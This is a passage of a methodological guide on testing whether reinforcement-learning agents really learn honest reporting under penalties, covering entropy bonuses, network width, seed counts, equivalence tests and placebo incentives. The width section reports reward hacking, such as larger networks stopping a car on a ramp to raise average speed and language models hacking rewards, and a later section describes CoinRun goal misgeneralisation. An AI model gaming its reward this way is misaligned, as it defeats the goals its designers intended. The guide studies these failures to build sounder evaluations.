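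### Quantal response equilibrium

Economists use the same curve to describe people who make mistakes. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) assume that players choose better actions more often than worse ones, without always choosing the best, and that they expect other players to do the same. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of choice probabilities consistent with these assumptions for every player. In the most common version, logit, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff). With two actions and λ = 1/β, this is the formula for the reporting game.

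The equilibrium part matters when one player's payoff depends on what others do. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses a version of matching pennies in which player 1 wins 1 if both coins show heads, 2 if both show tails and nothing otherwise. Player 2 loses whatever player 1 wins. In the Nash equilibrium, both players play heads two thirds of the time.

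Solving the logit formula for both players together gives a different answer. At β = 0.1, player 1 plays heads 64% of the time and player 2 plays heads 69% of the time. At β = 1, they play heads 48% and 64% of the time. Player 1's most likely action changes from heads to tails, partly because the bonus affects player 1 directly and partly because player 2 also behaves differently. An experimenter who compared trained agents with the Nash equilibrium would conclude that they had failed to learn, even if both had found the exact equilibrium of the game with the bonus.

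Attributing a mismatch between agents and theory to quantal response may not explain anything. Quantal response equilibrium assumes that each player sees the payoffs with random errors. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) shows that if the researcher is free to choose how the errors are distributed, the theory can fit any pattern of behaviour in which players use every action at least some of the time, even if the errors must average zero and be independent across actions.

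For example, suppose an agent misreports 90% of the time at Π = 5, where honesty is better by 1. A researcher could assume that the agent underestimates the payoff of honesty by 1.5 nine times in ten and overestimates it by 13.5 the rest of the time. These errors average zero, and an agent that always chose what looked best would misreport 90% of the time. This assumption fits the observed rate exactly, but the same method could have fitted any other percentage between 0 and 100.

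Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) point out that the theory makes sharp, testable predictions under the usual, stricter assumption that the errors for all actions are independent draws from the same distribution. With two actions, such errors can't make the worse action more common, so the agent that misreports 90% of the time at Π = 5 would refute this version of the theory.

A logit curve with an adjustable β is still very flexible if the experimenter tests only one penalty. At Π = 5, a β of 1.18 fits 70% honesty, and a β of 0.22 fits 99%. Testing a second penalty is more informative because the same β has to fit both results. If β is 1.18, honesty should rise to 95% at Π = 8. Haile and colleagues similarly recommend testing how behaviour changes across related games while restricting how the errors can change.

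Experimenters who train agents can set β themselves, whereas those who study people have to estimate it. With unscaled rewards and β set to 0.2, the formula predicts 99.3% honest reports at Π = 5. If the trained agent is honest only 70% of the time, the entropy bonus cannot explain the gap. Fitting β to the agent's behaviour would give 1.18, which would match the 70% exactly and hide the discrepancy.

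### Coefficients that worked in other games

Rudolph and colleagues suspected that PPO had a poor reputation in games with hidden information because earlier studies had used too little entropy. They compared seven algorithms on five two-player games, including liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. For each algorithm they drew 50 combinations of settings and trained each combination on three seeds in every game. They then retrained the five best combinations for each algorithm and game on ten new seeds, bringing the total to 7,000 runs.

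The four more specialised algorithms did not outperform PPO and two similar policy-gradient methods. For these three methods, average exploitability, or how much an ideal opponent could gain against them, was lowest with an entropy coefficient β between 0.05 and 0.2. The default values in seven popular libraries range from 0 to 0.01. An experimenter who kept a default value might have concluded that PPO could not learn these games.

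The new seeds remove the part of the winning settings' score that is due to luck. If 50 settings were equally good and the exploitability of individual runs had a standard deviation of 0.1, the setting with the best three-seed average would look about 0.13 better than it is. An experimenter who picks the β at which agents look most honest would overstate their honesty for the same reason.

A moderate entropy coefficient worked best in a smaller experiment. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) trained a PPO agent on a four-player card game won by the first player to get rid of all their cards. Without an entropy bonus, the agent often gave one action a probability above 90%, even in the opening play, where the best choice was unclear.

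| β | Wins against the strongest scripted opponents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37.1% |
| 0.05 | 43.5% |
| 0.10 | 39.7% |

An average player would win 25% of these games. The table gives results from one training run per coefficient, tested over 1,000 games. The difference between 0.05 and 0.10 is less than two standard errors, even before allowing for differences between training seeds. The evidence that some entropy regularisation helped is stronger, but it also comes from comparing single runs. Win rates against scripted opponents don't show how the agent would do against a player who had studied its weaknesses, so Patwa's results are not directly comparable with measures of exploitability.

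Neither study's coefficients are a good guide for an honesty mechanism. All five of Rudolph and colleagues' games are zero-sum, and four of them are quite similar. In many games with hidden information, a predictable player is easy to beat, so good strategies involve some randomness, which the entropy bonus encourages. In a truthful auction or the reporting game, however, the designer wants the agent to choose honesty every time. A coefficient of 0.2, which worked well in the zero-sum games, would raise the 90% threshold in the reporting game from 3.75 to 4.30.

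An auction can have several equilibria with different prices and profits, and the entropy bonus can affect which one the agents reach. In a two-player zero-sum game, it matters little which equilibrium training finds, because a player's payoff is the same in all of them.

### Running the sweep

The procedure below separates the two effects of the bonus.

1. Fix the units of the reward and turn off automatic rescaling, or record the standard deviation that the program divides by.
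2. Choose values of β that cover several orders of magnitude, such as 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and penalties on both sides of the threshold.
3. Calculate the predicted share of honest reports for each combination before training.
4. Train new agents with β held constant, using different seeds from any used to choose other settings.
5. Train a second group that starts at each β and lowers it gradually to zero, then continues training for a while without a bonus.
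6. Freeze the policies and measure honesty twice, once when the agent samples from its probabilities and once when it always takes its most likely action.
7. Compare each run with the prediction for its own β.

For the reporting game, penalties of 2.5, 5 and 7.5 give margins of −1, 1 and 3. At β = 1, the predicted shares of honest reports are 27%, 73% and 95%. At β = 0.1 or lower, they are very close to 0%, 100% and 100%. With 1,000 test rounds, the standard error at 73% is 1.4 percentage points, so the experimenter can easily tell an agent that follows the bonus from one that is always honest.

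The formula puts the probability of honesty above one half whenever the margin is positive, so an agent that has learned the best policy for its β will switch to honesty at 3.75 when measured by its most likely action, whatever β is. If the agent passes at Π = 5 when it takes its most likely action but fails when it samples, the bonus is a plausible cause. If it fails both ways, the problem is in training. This check works less well in games between players. In the matching pennies example at β = 1, player 1's most likely action is tails, although heads is more likely in the Nash equilibrium.

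In the second group of agents, β falls to zero, which shows whether they stay honest without the bonus. The bonus can help these agents explore early on without affecting which policy is best at the end. Kubicek and colleagues report that similar schedules lead to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, at least for simplified versions of the algorithms.

Lowering β too quickly can leave an agent stuck with a mixed policy for a long time. At Π = 3.8 and β = 0.2, the best policy is honest only 55% of the time. Once the entropy bonus is gone, the small margin provides only a weak learning signal, so the agent may need far more training to become reliably honest. An experimenter who stops early could mistake slow learning for indifference to the penalty.

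The schedule for β can also determine which equilibrium the agents reach. In the stag hunt, when β is very large, each hunter chooses almost at random, so the other does better by hunting hares. If β falls slowly enough for the hunters to adapt, both end up hunting hares. Agents that started with a small β and a habit of hunting the stag could have stayed at the better equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey prove that the logit version selects a single Nash equilibrium in almost all games as the errors shrink to zero, but it may not be the one the designer wanted. In games with several equilibria, the experimenter should therefore repeat the sweep from different starting values of β.

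Kubicek and colleagues also describe a method that needs no schedule. It penalises the agent for moving away from a reference policy, and updates the reference as the agent learns. In the reporting game, if the agent fully adjusts between updates, each update raises the log-odds of honesty by the margin divided by the penalty weight. With a weight of 1 and Π = 5, an agent that starts at 50% honesty goes to 73%, then 88%, 95% and 98%. At Π = 3.8 it still reaches 90%, after 55 updates, because this method does not pull the agent back towards randomness.

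The pattern across the sweep suggests where a failure comes from.

| Result at Π = 5 | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Honesty matches the prediction at every β | Training found the best policy for each coefficient |
| Honesty is too low at small β but matches at larger β | Too little exploration |
| Honesty is too low at every β | The algorithm, the network or an error in the reward |
| Honesty is too high at large β | The bonus is weaker than its setting suggests, often because of rescaling |

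These explanations need further checks. For example, an experimenter who suspects that the agents explored too little can start one group of new agents at 50% honesty and another at 1%, both with a small β. If only the second group keeps misreporting, the penalty is large enough and the problem is the low initial honesty.

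## Varying network width and random seeds

The formula for the entropy bonus gives the best policy at each penalty, but a network may be too small to represent that policy. Networks of the same size, trained under the same settings, can also learn different policies because their random seeds differ. An experimenter who trains only one size of network a few times can therefore mistake a limit of the network, or an unrepresentative set of runs, for an effect of the incentive.

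### Honesty that comes from incapacity

Suppose the quantities in the reporting game are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the inspector never checks a report when the true quantity is between 0.45 and 0.55. At Π = 5, misreporting gains 3 inside this range and loses 1 on average outside it. The best policy misreports only inside the range and earns an average of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 a round.

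A network with a single hidden unit cannot represent this policy. With the usual activation functions, the unit's output can only rise or only fall as the quantity grows, so the agent can switch between honesty and misreporting at most once. If it misreports everything above 0.45, it gains 0.3 inside the range but loses 0.45 above it. No other policy with one switch earns more than zero either, so a one-unit network does best by always reporting honestly. Two units are enough to represent the profitable policy, because together they can produce a score that dips in the middle and rises again.

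An experimenter who trained only one-unit networks would see perfect honesty, which would disappear in wider networks under the same incentive. A search for profitable deviations can miss them for the same reason. If it trains another one-unit network, it will return a regret of zero, while a wider network could find the full 0.3. The search should therefore use a network at least as wide as any the designer might later deploy.

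Narrow agents might also be able to represent the lie but fail to find it. To check, the experimenter can label each quantity with the more profitable choice and train the narrow network to copy the labels. If it can't copy them, it is probably too small; otherwise, the honesty is more likely to come from poor exploration or some other feature of training.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of different sizes on nine deliberately flawed rewards. In one task, the agent controls a car merging onto a busy highway. The intended goal was short commutes, but the reward was for high average speed. Small networks let the car merge, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway did not have to slow down. This raised average speed even though the stopped car made no progress. True performance fell as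 networks grew in five of the nine cases, and in four of them the fall was sudden. Pan and colleagues' trusted reference network for the merging task had one hidden layer of four units.

The small networks' good behaviour was not evidence that the reward was sound. However, Pan and colleagues varied width and depth together, so their results are about overall network size rather than width alone. The results also don't show whether the small networks could not represent the exploit or never found it.

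More capable agents do not always exploit a reward more. In an Atari game where Pan and colleagues rewarded a pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks mostly flew better and did better on the true objective. The evidence from language models is mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports an environment in which visible reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that less capable coding models tended to hack more. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hacking became rarer as model size increased but did not disappear.

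The direction of the effect probably depends on whether the exploit or the intended behaviour is harder to learn. In the reporting game with an uninspected range, lying requires the larger network. In the energy market, honest bidding may require it, because households have to estimate their own valuations. A wider network could then look more honest only because it estimates valuations better.

A narrow network can also make it harder to detect that an agent responds to incentives. If the penalty Π and the detection rate ρ both vary, honest reporting earns more whenever ρΠ exceeds 3, so the boundary between the two choices is a curve. A one-unit network can switch only along a straight line. If that line is correct at Π = 3 with ρ = 1 and at Π = 10 with ρ = 0.3, then at Π = 5 the agent switches at ρ = 0.8 instead of the correct 0.6. At Π = 5 and ρ = 0.7, it would misreport and earn 0.5 less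 per round than if it reported honestly, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it ignored the penalty.

### How width affects training

Width also changes how a network learns. Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the variance of a layer's output grows in proportion to its number of inputs, unless the weights shrink to compensate. Without smaller weights, going from 64 to 128 units would double the variance. Common initialisation schemes give wider networks smaller starting weights, but the experimenter then changes the initialisation along with the width. *Scaling Effects and Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Actor Critic Algorithms* (2026) analyses shallow networks mathematically as they widen, and finds a trade-off between bias and variance that depends on how the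 initial weights scale.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues found that gradients weakened in deeper and wider networks when the task kept changing during training, as it does in reinforcement learning. The collapse in Atari scores came mostly from depth, so it is weak evidence that a moderately wider network would become unstable.

The best learning rate can also depend on the network. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) tried three learning rates for a wide network on a small grid task in which the agent must pick up a red ball within 32 steps. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards both learning early and learning well, the three rates scored 0.62, 0.58 and 0.12. An experimenter who used only the worst rate might have concluded that the wide network could not learn the task.

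PPO trains two networks, which may respond differently to width. The policy network, or actor, chooses actions. The critic estimates future reward, and the algorithm uses these estimates to calculate advantages. *FERPO* (2026) tested a simulated walking robot with the actor kept at 512 units and the critic reduced from 124 to 62. Average return fell from 23.04 to 6.29 with one algorithm and from 22.12 to 4.19 with another. Each average came from only two seeds, but both drops are very large.

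Bian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RN-D*, varied the width of a PPO actor but not the critic. On a humanoid walking task, the largest gains came from widening the actor from 64 units to 128 or 256. At 512 units, the final return was similar or slightly lower. On a block-stacking task, wider actors mostly succeeded sooner but ended with similar success rates. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) also reports steady but diminishing gains from width on a walking task.

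A width result should therefore state which network changed, and so should a depth result. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), deepening the critic mattered more than deepening the actor in two of three environments, and less in the third.

Sometimes width matters much less than what the network can observe. In Reveron-Fonseca's grid task, the reward shrinks with time, so it helps to know how many steps have passed. Widening a network without memory from 2,919 weights to 11,401 raised its success rate from 61.9% to 65.1%. Giving a network of the larger size the current time step as an input raised the rate to 91.7%. Similarly, a frozen energy trader cannot respond to a penalty it does not observe, however wide its network is.

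### Why similar curves at two widths are weak evidence

The energy-auction study compared widths of 64 and 128, a narrow range, and found only mild differences. Doubling the width of two hidden layers roughly quadruples the number of weights between them, whereas Pan and colleagues changed the total number of weights by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) describes a study that varied width alone, from 256 units to 4,096. If a network needs 20 units or 2,000 to produce a profitable lie, networks of 64 and 128 will behave alike, and comparing them will not reveal the width required.

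The choice of penalties to test can also hide differences between widths. At Π = 20, agents of almost any width should learn honesty, so similar results there don't show whether width matters. If the penalty rises in coarse steps of 1, two widths that need penalties of 3.1 and 3.9 will both appear to need 4.

Even at well-chosen penalties, two widths may still differ when a test finds no significant difference between them. Reveron-Fonseca estimated the effect of width at 3.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 5.8. The interval includes zero, so the effect is not statistically significant. But the wider network was ahead on nine of the ten seeds, and the data are compatible with a gain of more than five points.

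An equivalence test assumes the opposite, that the difference is too large to ignore, unless the data rule this out. Before training, the experimenter chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. In the reporting game at Π = 5, a difference of five percentage points in the share of honest reports changes the average payoff by 0.05 a round, which a designer might accept. After training, the experimenter calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference in this share between the two widths. If the whole interval lies between −5 and 5 points, the widths are equivalent at that margin. The interval is 90% because the test combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a difference of 5 points or more and the other against −5 points or less.

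Suppose agents are honest on average 93% of the time at width 64 and 91% at width 128, with a standard deviation across seeds of eight percentage points at each width.

| Seeds per width | 90% interval for the difference | Equivalent within five points? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4.2 to 8.2 | Not established |
| 50 | −0.7 to 4.7 | Yes |

An ordinary significance test would find no difference in either case. If the two widths gave identical results, the experimenter would need about 45 seeds per width for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence. Few studies of incentives run that many, so most claims that width makes no difference come from studies too small to support them.

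The margin also helps to avoid overstating small differences. Reveron-Fonseca decided in advance that a network with memory would have to beat a memory-free network of equal size by at least 15 points for the advantage to count. The measured advantage was statistically significant but only 3.3 points, so the hypothesis failed.

### What changes from seed to seed

In the basic reporting game, the seed mostly affects how quickly an agent learns and whether it gets stuck. When agents affect each other, it can also determine which equilibrium they reach.

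Suppose ten agents share one inspector, who normally catches a misreport with probability 0.8. If more than half of the agents misreport, the inspector is overstretched and catches each misreport with probability 0.4. At Π = 5, honesty is better by 1 when the others are honest, and misreporting is better by 1 when the others misreport. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, and chance early in training can determine which one the agents reach.

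*On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) gives evidence of this from games in which one player knows something the other doesn't and sends it a message. Each combination of algorithm and starting condition had 50 seeds. Games with several pooling equilibria, in which the sender gives the same message whatever it knows, were the only ones where convergence depended on the seed for every algorithm. The standard deviations imply that exactly half of the 50 runs converged for some combinations. In most other games the seed made little difference, although one PPO combination failed to converge in one of its 50 runs.

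An average can hide this kind of split. Consider two experiments at Π = 5, each with ten runs.

| | Every run half honest | Five runs honest, five dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of honest reports | 50% | 50% |
| Standard deviation across runs | 0 | 53 points |
| Worst run | 50% honest | Never honest |

In the experiment where every run is half honest, the agents may have a large entropy bonus or may have learned nothing about the penalty. In the experiment where the runs split, the same training procedure produces fully honest agents in half of the runs and fully dishonest agents in the other half. A designer who deploys copies of one trained agent would get a steady mixture of true and false reports in the first case, and would face an even chance that every report is false in the second.

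The split can have more than one cause, and regret helps to identify which. If the dishonest agents are stuck, each has a regret of 1, and better exploration should help. If they have reached the bad equilibrium with the overstretched inspector, their regret is zero and more exploration might not help. A penalty above 3/0.4 = 7.5 would remove that equilibrium, because honesty would be the best response even when everyone else misreports.

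A small sample of seeds can miss one of the clusters. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), which presents a set of games that mix cooperation and competition, reports an experiment whose first seven seeds seem to have come mostly from the higher of two clusters. Additional seeds added more results from the lower cluster. A dip test, which checks whether data have more than one peak, supported the two-cluster explanation for two algorithms. A third algorithm's results looked similar on a plot, but the test did not support two clusters, so the paper describes them only as highly variable.

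A wide spread in results can come from slow learning rather than separate groups of agents. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) reports win rates for all ten seeds of a competitive PPO experiment, ranging from 55.7% to 93.9%. The two weakest agents were still improving when measured, so the paper attributes their results to slow learning. In the reporting game, training the weakest runs for longer would help distinguish slow learners from stuck ones.

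### When no run fails

If every run ends in honesty, the experimenter can still calculate how often training might fail. With a true failure rate of f, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Seeds, all honest | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
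| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |

Five successes out of five are therefore compatible with a training process that fails almost half the time. For larger numbers of seeds, 3/n is a good approximation of the upper bound on the failure rate, where n is the number of seeds. The energy-auction study did not report how many seeds it used, so readers cannot calculate this bound for its results.

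Two-sided intervals are slightly wider. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 92.9% to 100% for a new seed's chance of success after all 50 seeds succeeded. The failure rate could therefore be as high as 7.1%, compared with 5.8% under the one-sided formula.

The same reasoning applies to the written claims in the reporting game, which require at least 18 of 20 seeds to meet the criterion. If exactly 18 do, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 28%. The rule can also reject a fairly reliable process. If training succeeds 90% of the time, about a third of 20-seed experiments will have three or more failures. A designer who wants to show a failure rate below 5% with the same confidence needs at least 59 seeds, and more if the plan allows any failures.

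The bound covers only new runs of the same training process. If the designer deploys one frozen policy, that policy's test results matter more than the failure rate of other runs, as long as the tests cover the situations it will encounter.

### Treating each run as one observation

Each training run should count as one observation, however many test rounds follow it. Suppose each agent in the experiment with five honest and five dishonest runs plays 1,000 test rounds. An experimenter who treated the 10,000 reports as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.5 percentage points for the average. The correct figure, based on ten runs, is 17 points. Extra rounds measure each agent more precisely but do not show how the next run will turn out. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) puts it, 200 evaluation questions "do not provide 200 independent training seeds".

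Agents that learn together also count as one observation. Twelve households in the same simulated market affect each other's prices, so five runs of that market provide five observations, not 60.

Confusing the two levels can make noise look like an effect of the reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) measures how far the model's actions depended on its reasoning in three runs under each of two rewards. The results were 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 under one reward and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 under the other. The effect in each run was statistically significant relative to that run's own controls, but under the first reward it changed sign between seeds. The variation between runs was larger than the difference between the rewards.

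In 2018, Henderson and colleagues showed that changing the seed or implementation details could alter the results of deep reinforcement learning, and Colas and colleagues worked out how many seeds a comparison needs. In 2021, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting intervals instead of single averages. Rawat recounts that when Agarwal's group applied its methods to an Atari benchmark, several widely cited improvements disappeared or reversed.

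A standard calculation gives the number of seeds per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the 5% level, when results have a standard deviation σ across seeds:

n ≈ 16(σ/δ)².

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, uses this kind of calculation. Given the measured variation, detecting a gain of five percentage points takes 16 seeds per group, a gain of three takes 44, and a gain of two takes 99. These figures imply a σ of about five points. If runs split into fully honest and fully dishonest, σ is close to 50 points, and detecting even a 20-point difference takes about 100 seeds per group.

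The guide also warns against using the variation between checkpoints of a single run, or between test questions, as σ when calculating how many seeds a study needs.

Small samples can't measure σ reliably either. *CRAX* (2026) ran 20 seeds on eight tasks and calculated how precise the results would have been with fewer. The 95% interval was about ±90% of the average score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. It also warns that a few seeds can understate the variation. For example, if one run in ten fails, five seeds will include no failures 59% of the time.

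Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed runs, can't correct for this. If all five runs are fully honest, every resample is too, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The upper bound of 45% on the failure rate is much more informative.

Using the same seeds in both groups can reduce the noise in a comparison only if a seed that does well in one group tends to do well in the other, as *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains. Pairing probably helps less when comparing widths, because networks of different sizes can't share the same initial weights, so runs with the same seed have less in common. Reveron-Fonseca paired 30 seeds between a small network and a larger one with memory. The reported interval implies that the gap between the two networks had a standard deviation of about 12 points, the same as unrelated seeds would have produced.

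#### Averages that leave out failures

Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues proposed, among other methods, the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest so that a few extreme runs don't dominate a comparison between algorithms. In a test of honesty, though, those extreme runs may be the most important finding. If 15 of 20 agents always report honestly and five never do, the ordinary mean is 75%, but the interquartile mean drops all five dishonest agents and gives 100%.

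An alternative is to count the runs that meet a standard. In *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) scored agents on a memory test by the percentage of runs whose average regret was less than 75% of a random policy's. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) also counts runs, using 25 seeds and a threshold for each game.

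However, yes-or-no verdicts can be very noisy. Reveron-Fonseca counted an agent as having "acquired" the grid task if its success rate reached a threshold, usually 75%, in two consecutive evaluations of 32 episodes. Replaying 30 saved agents with new random numbers changed the verdict for eight of them. Detecting a ten-point difference would have taken 93 seeds with this verdict but only 11 with the final success rate.

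Most of that noise came from the short evaluations. At a true success rate of 75%, a result from 32 episodes has a standard error of almost eight points. Test rounds in the reporting game take little compute, so an experimenter can run 10,000 with each agent and measure 95% honesty with a standard error of 0.2 points. The verdicts will then be reliable except for agents very close to the cut-off. It is still best to plot every run separately, alongside the mean and its interval, so that readers can see clusters and apply a different cut-off.

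### Crossing width, entropy and incentive

The effects of width and entropy can depend on each other, so varying one setting at a time may miss a failure. Suppose that at Π = 5 all 30 runs become honest at width 8, whether β is 0.001 or 0.1. At width 256, all 30 become honest with β = 0.1, but only 18 do with β = 0.001. An experimenter who starts at width 8 and β = 0.1 and varies each setting separately from there will see only honest agents.

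Published studies often vary either network width or the random seed, but not both. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues trained ten PPO agents at each of five entropy settings, with the width fixed at 64. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) combined five entropy coefficients from 0.001 to 10 with different values of two learning rates and one other setting, and ran each of the 625 combinations 200 times per task. All the networks had layers of 256 units.

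A full sweep is affordable in the reporting game.

| Setting | Values | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 1, 8, 64 and 256 | Includes networks too small for some lies |
| β | 0.001, 0.1 and 1 | Covers weak exploration and a strong pull towards randomness |
| Penalty Π | 2.5, 5 and 7.5 | Gives margins of −1, 1 and 3 |
| Evaluation seeds | 30 per combination | Bounds the failure rate at 9.5% if no run fails |

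This takes 4 × 3 × 3 × 30 = 1,080 runs. The formula for the best policy under an entropy bonus contains the margin and β but not the width, so it predicts the same share of honest reports at all four widths. Equivalence tests between widths can check this prediction.

The experimenter should also repeat part of the sweep with the uninspected range between 0.45 and 0.55. Doing this at Π = 5 and the two smaller values of β adds 240 runs. One-unit networks should stay honest, and wider ones should misreport in about a tenth of rounds. If the wider networks stay honest too, either training is failing to find a profitable lie or the code has a bug. In both cases, their honesty in the ordinary game becomes less convincing.

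Before the main runs, the experimenter should choose a learning rate for each width using separate tuning seeds. Testing three rates at three penalties with five seeds takes 45 runs per width. The choice should depend on average payoff, not honesty. At Π = 2.5, misreporting earns the highest payoff, so this criterion doesn't favour settings that make agents look honest. Reveron-Fonseca followed a similar procedure, with three tuning seeds that were excluded from later results. The final scores came from 64 new maps, which the software kept sealed until the analysis plan was fixed.

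Each width should keep its chosen learning rate at every penalty. Otherwise a difference between Π = 2.5 and Π = 5 could come from the learning rate instead of the incentive. To measure how much tuning for each task matters, Adkins and colleagues define an algorithm's sensitivity as its average score when the settings are tuned separately for each task, minus its average score under the best single setting for all tasks. An experimenter can treat each penalty as a task and score payoffs from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best.

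| Learning rate | Score at Π = 2.5 | Score at Π = 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 0.003 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

Separate tuning gives a perfect average of 1.0, and the best single rate gives 0.9, so the sensitivity is 0.1. With separate tuning, the agents would seem to respond perfectly to the penalty, but part of that response would come from the tuning.

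Adkins and colleagues also count how many settings need separate tuning to keep 95% of the best average score. For some versions of PPO, performance levelled off after tuning three of the four settings. Rescaling the advantages raised PPO's tuned performance but also made it more sensitive to its settings, although many people expect rescaling to make an algorithm easier to tune. This is another reason to report whether the training code rescales advantages when comparing agents across penalties.

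With 36 combinations in the sweep, a few surprising results are likely by chance. The experimenter should decide in advance which comparisons the claim depends on and correct for their number, as Reveron-Fonseca did. The other combinations are still useful for finding where the behaviour breaks down.

Runs that crash or diverge belong in the results as well. Adkins and colleagues excluded any setting under which more than 10% of runs diverged, and for the rest they averaged only the runs that did not diverge. This measures how well a setting performs when training works, but it would be misleading in a test of incentives, because a setting that fails in one run out of 20 would look as reliable as one that never fails.

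## Changing the incentive to see what the agent follows

At Π = 5, an agent that follows the payoffs, one that avoids penalties and one that is honest by habit all behave the same way. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to change the incentive and see which explanation predicts the resulting behaviour. The weakest version of this test trains new agents under the changed incentive, while the strongest changes the incentive for a trained agent whose weights are frozen.

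### Retraining, reversal and placebo penalties

A retraining test is most useful when a cruder explanation predicts the opposite result. Suppose a sceptic thinks that agents become more honest as penalties grow. The experimenter could train one group at Π = 5 with the usual gain of 3, and another at Π = 7.5 with a gain of 7. The larger penalty reduces a misreporting agent's reward by 6 on average, which is less than the gain of 7, so the theory predicts that this group will misreport. If the experimenter records this prediction beforehand and it proves correct, the sceptic's explanation fails. The result is still about the training process, not any single trained agent.

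Each group needs fresh networks. Brown and Young found that old goals persist after retraining, and their mathematical model of the effect suggests why. In a simplified version, every colour and shape has a score, and an object's value is the sum of its colour and shape scores. Training on a goal changes only the scores of that goal's colour and shape, and it stops once the goal's value has risen to a fixed target. Suppose the target is 4 and all scores start at 0.

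| Training history | Red | Cross | Diamond | Value of red cross | Value of red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Red diamond only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The retrained agent has fully learned its new goal but still prefers the old one, and more training on the red diamond would not change this. Brown and Young fitted the full model only to agents with one stage of training, and it also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order probably matters less than the persistence of old scores. Brown and Young trained only one agent per training history.

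Reversing the incentive so that lying earns more reward tests whether something other than the incentive favours honesty. The margin is −1 at Π = 2.5 and +1 at Π = 5. A policy that starts at 50% honesty therefore gets an equally strong average push in each case, and the rewards are less noisy at Π = 2.5. If nearly all runs learn honesty at Π = 5 but many fail to learn misreporting at Π = 2.5, the network's starting point or the code may be biased towards honest reports.

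In an auction, the experimenter should also predict how the agents will misreport their valuations. Bids scattered widely around the true valuation would not show that agents had followed the reversed incentive, even though they would look dishonest. A better test would be to reward household agents for bidding 20% above their valuation and check whether their bids settle at that level.

A placebo penalty has the same size and frequency as the real one but does not depend on whether the agent lies. In the reporting game, the inspector could impose Π = 5 in 80% of rounds, whatever the agent reports. Honesty then earns −4 on average and misreporting earns −1. Misreporting is better by 3, as it would be without any penalty, so agents should misreport.

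Placebo penalties can nevertheless raise honesty, because they make rewards noisier. Suppose β is 1 and the training program divides advantages by their standard deviation. Without penalties, agents would learn to misreport almost every time. The placebo increases the standard deviation, which gives the entropy bonus more weight, and the best policy under the rescaled rewards is honest about 22% of the time. An experimenter who compared the real penalty only with no penalty would attribute to the incentive some honesty that comes from the noise. Comparing the real penalty with the placebo removes most of this error.

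### When training cannot tell two goals apart

Retraining, reversal and placebos test whether training responds to the incentive. To find out what the trained agents follow, the experimenter needs situations where habit, penalty avoidance and payoff maximisation lead to different reports, as in the earlier example where the penalty moves to honest reports. The best-known example of what can go wrong without such situations comes from a video game.

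In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

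The agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level instead of just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting agents pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going, which fits a goal of moving right and not one of reaching the wall.

It is hard to predict which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it mostly followed colour. Brown and Young's agents mostly followed shape. An agent that observes both the penalty and the detection rate might likewise learn to rely on only one of them.

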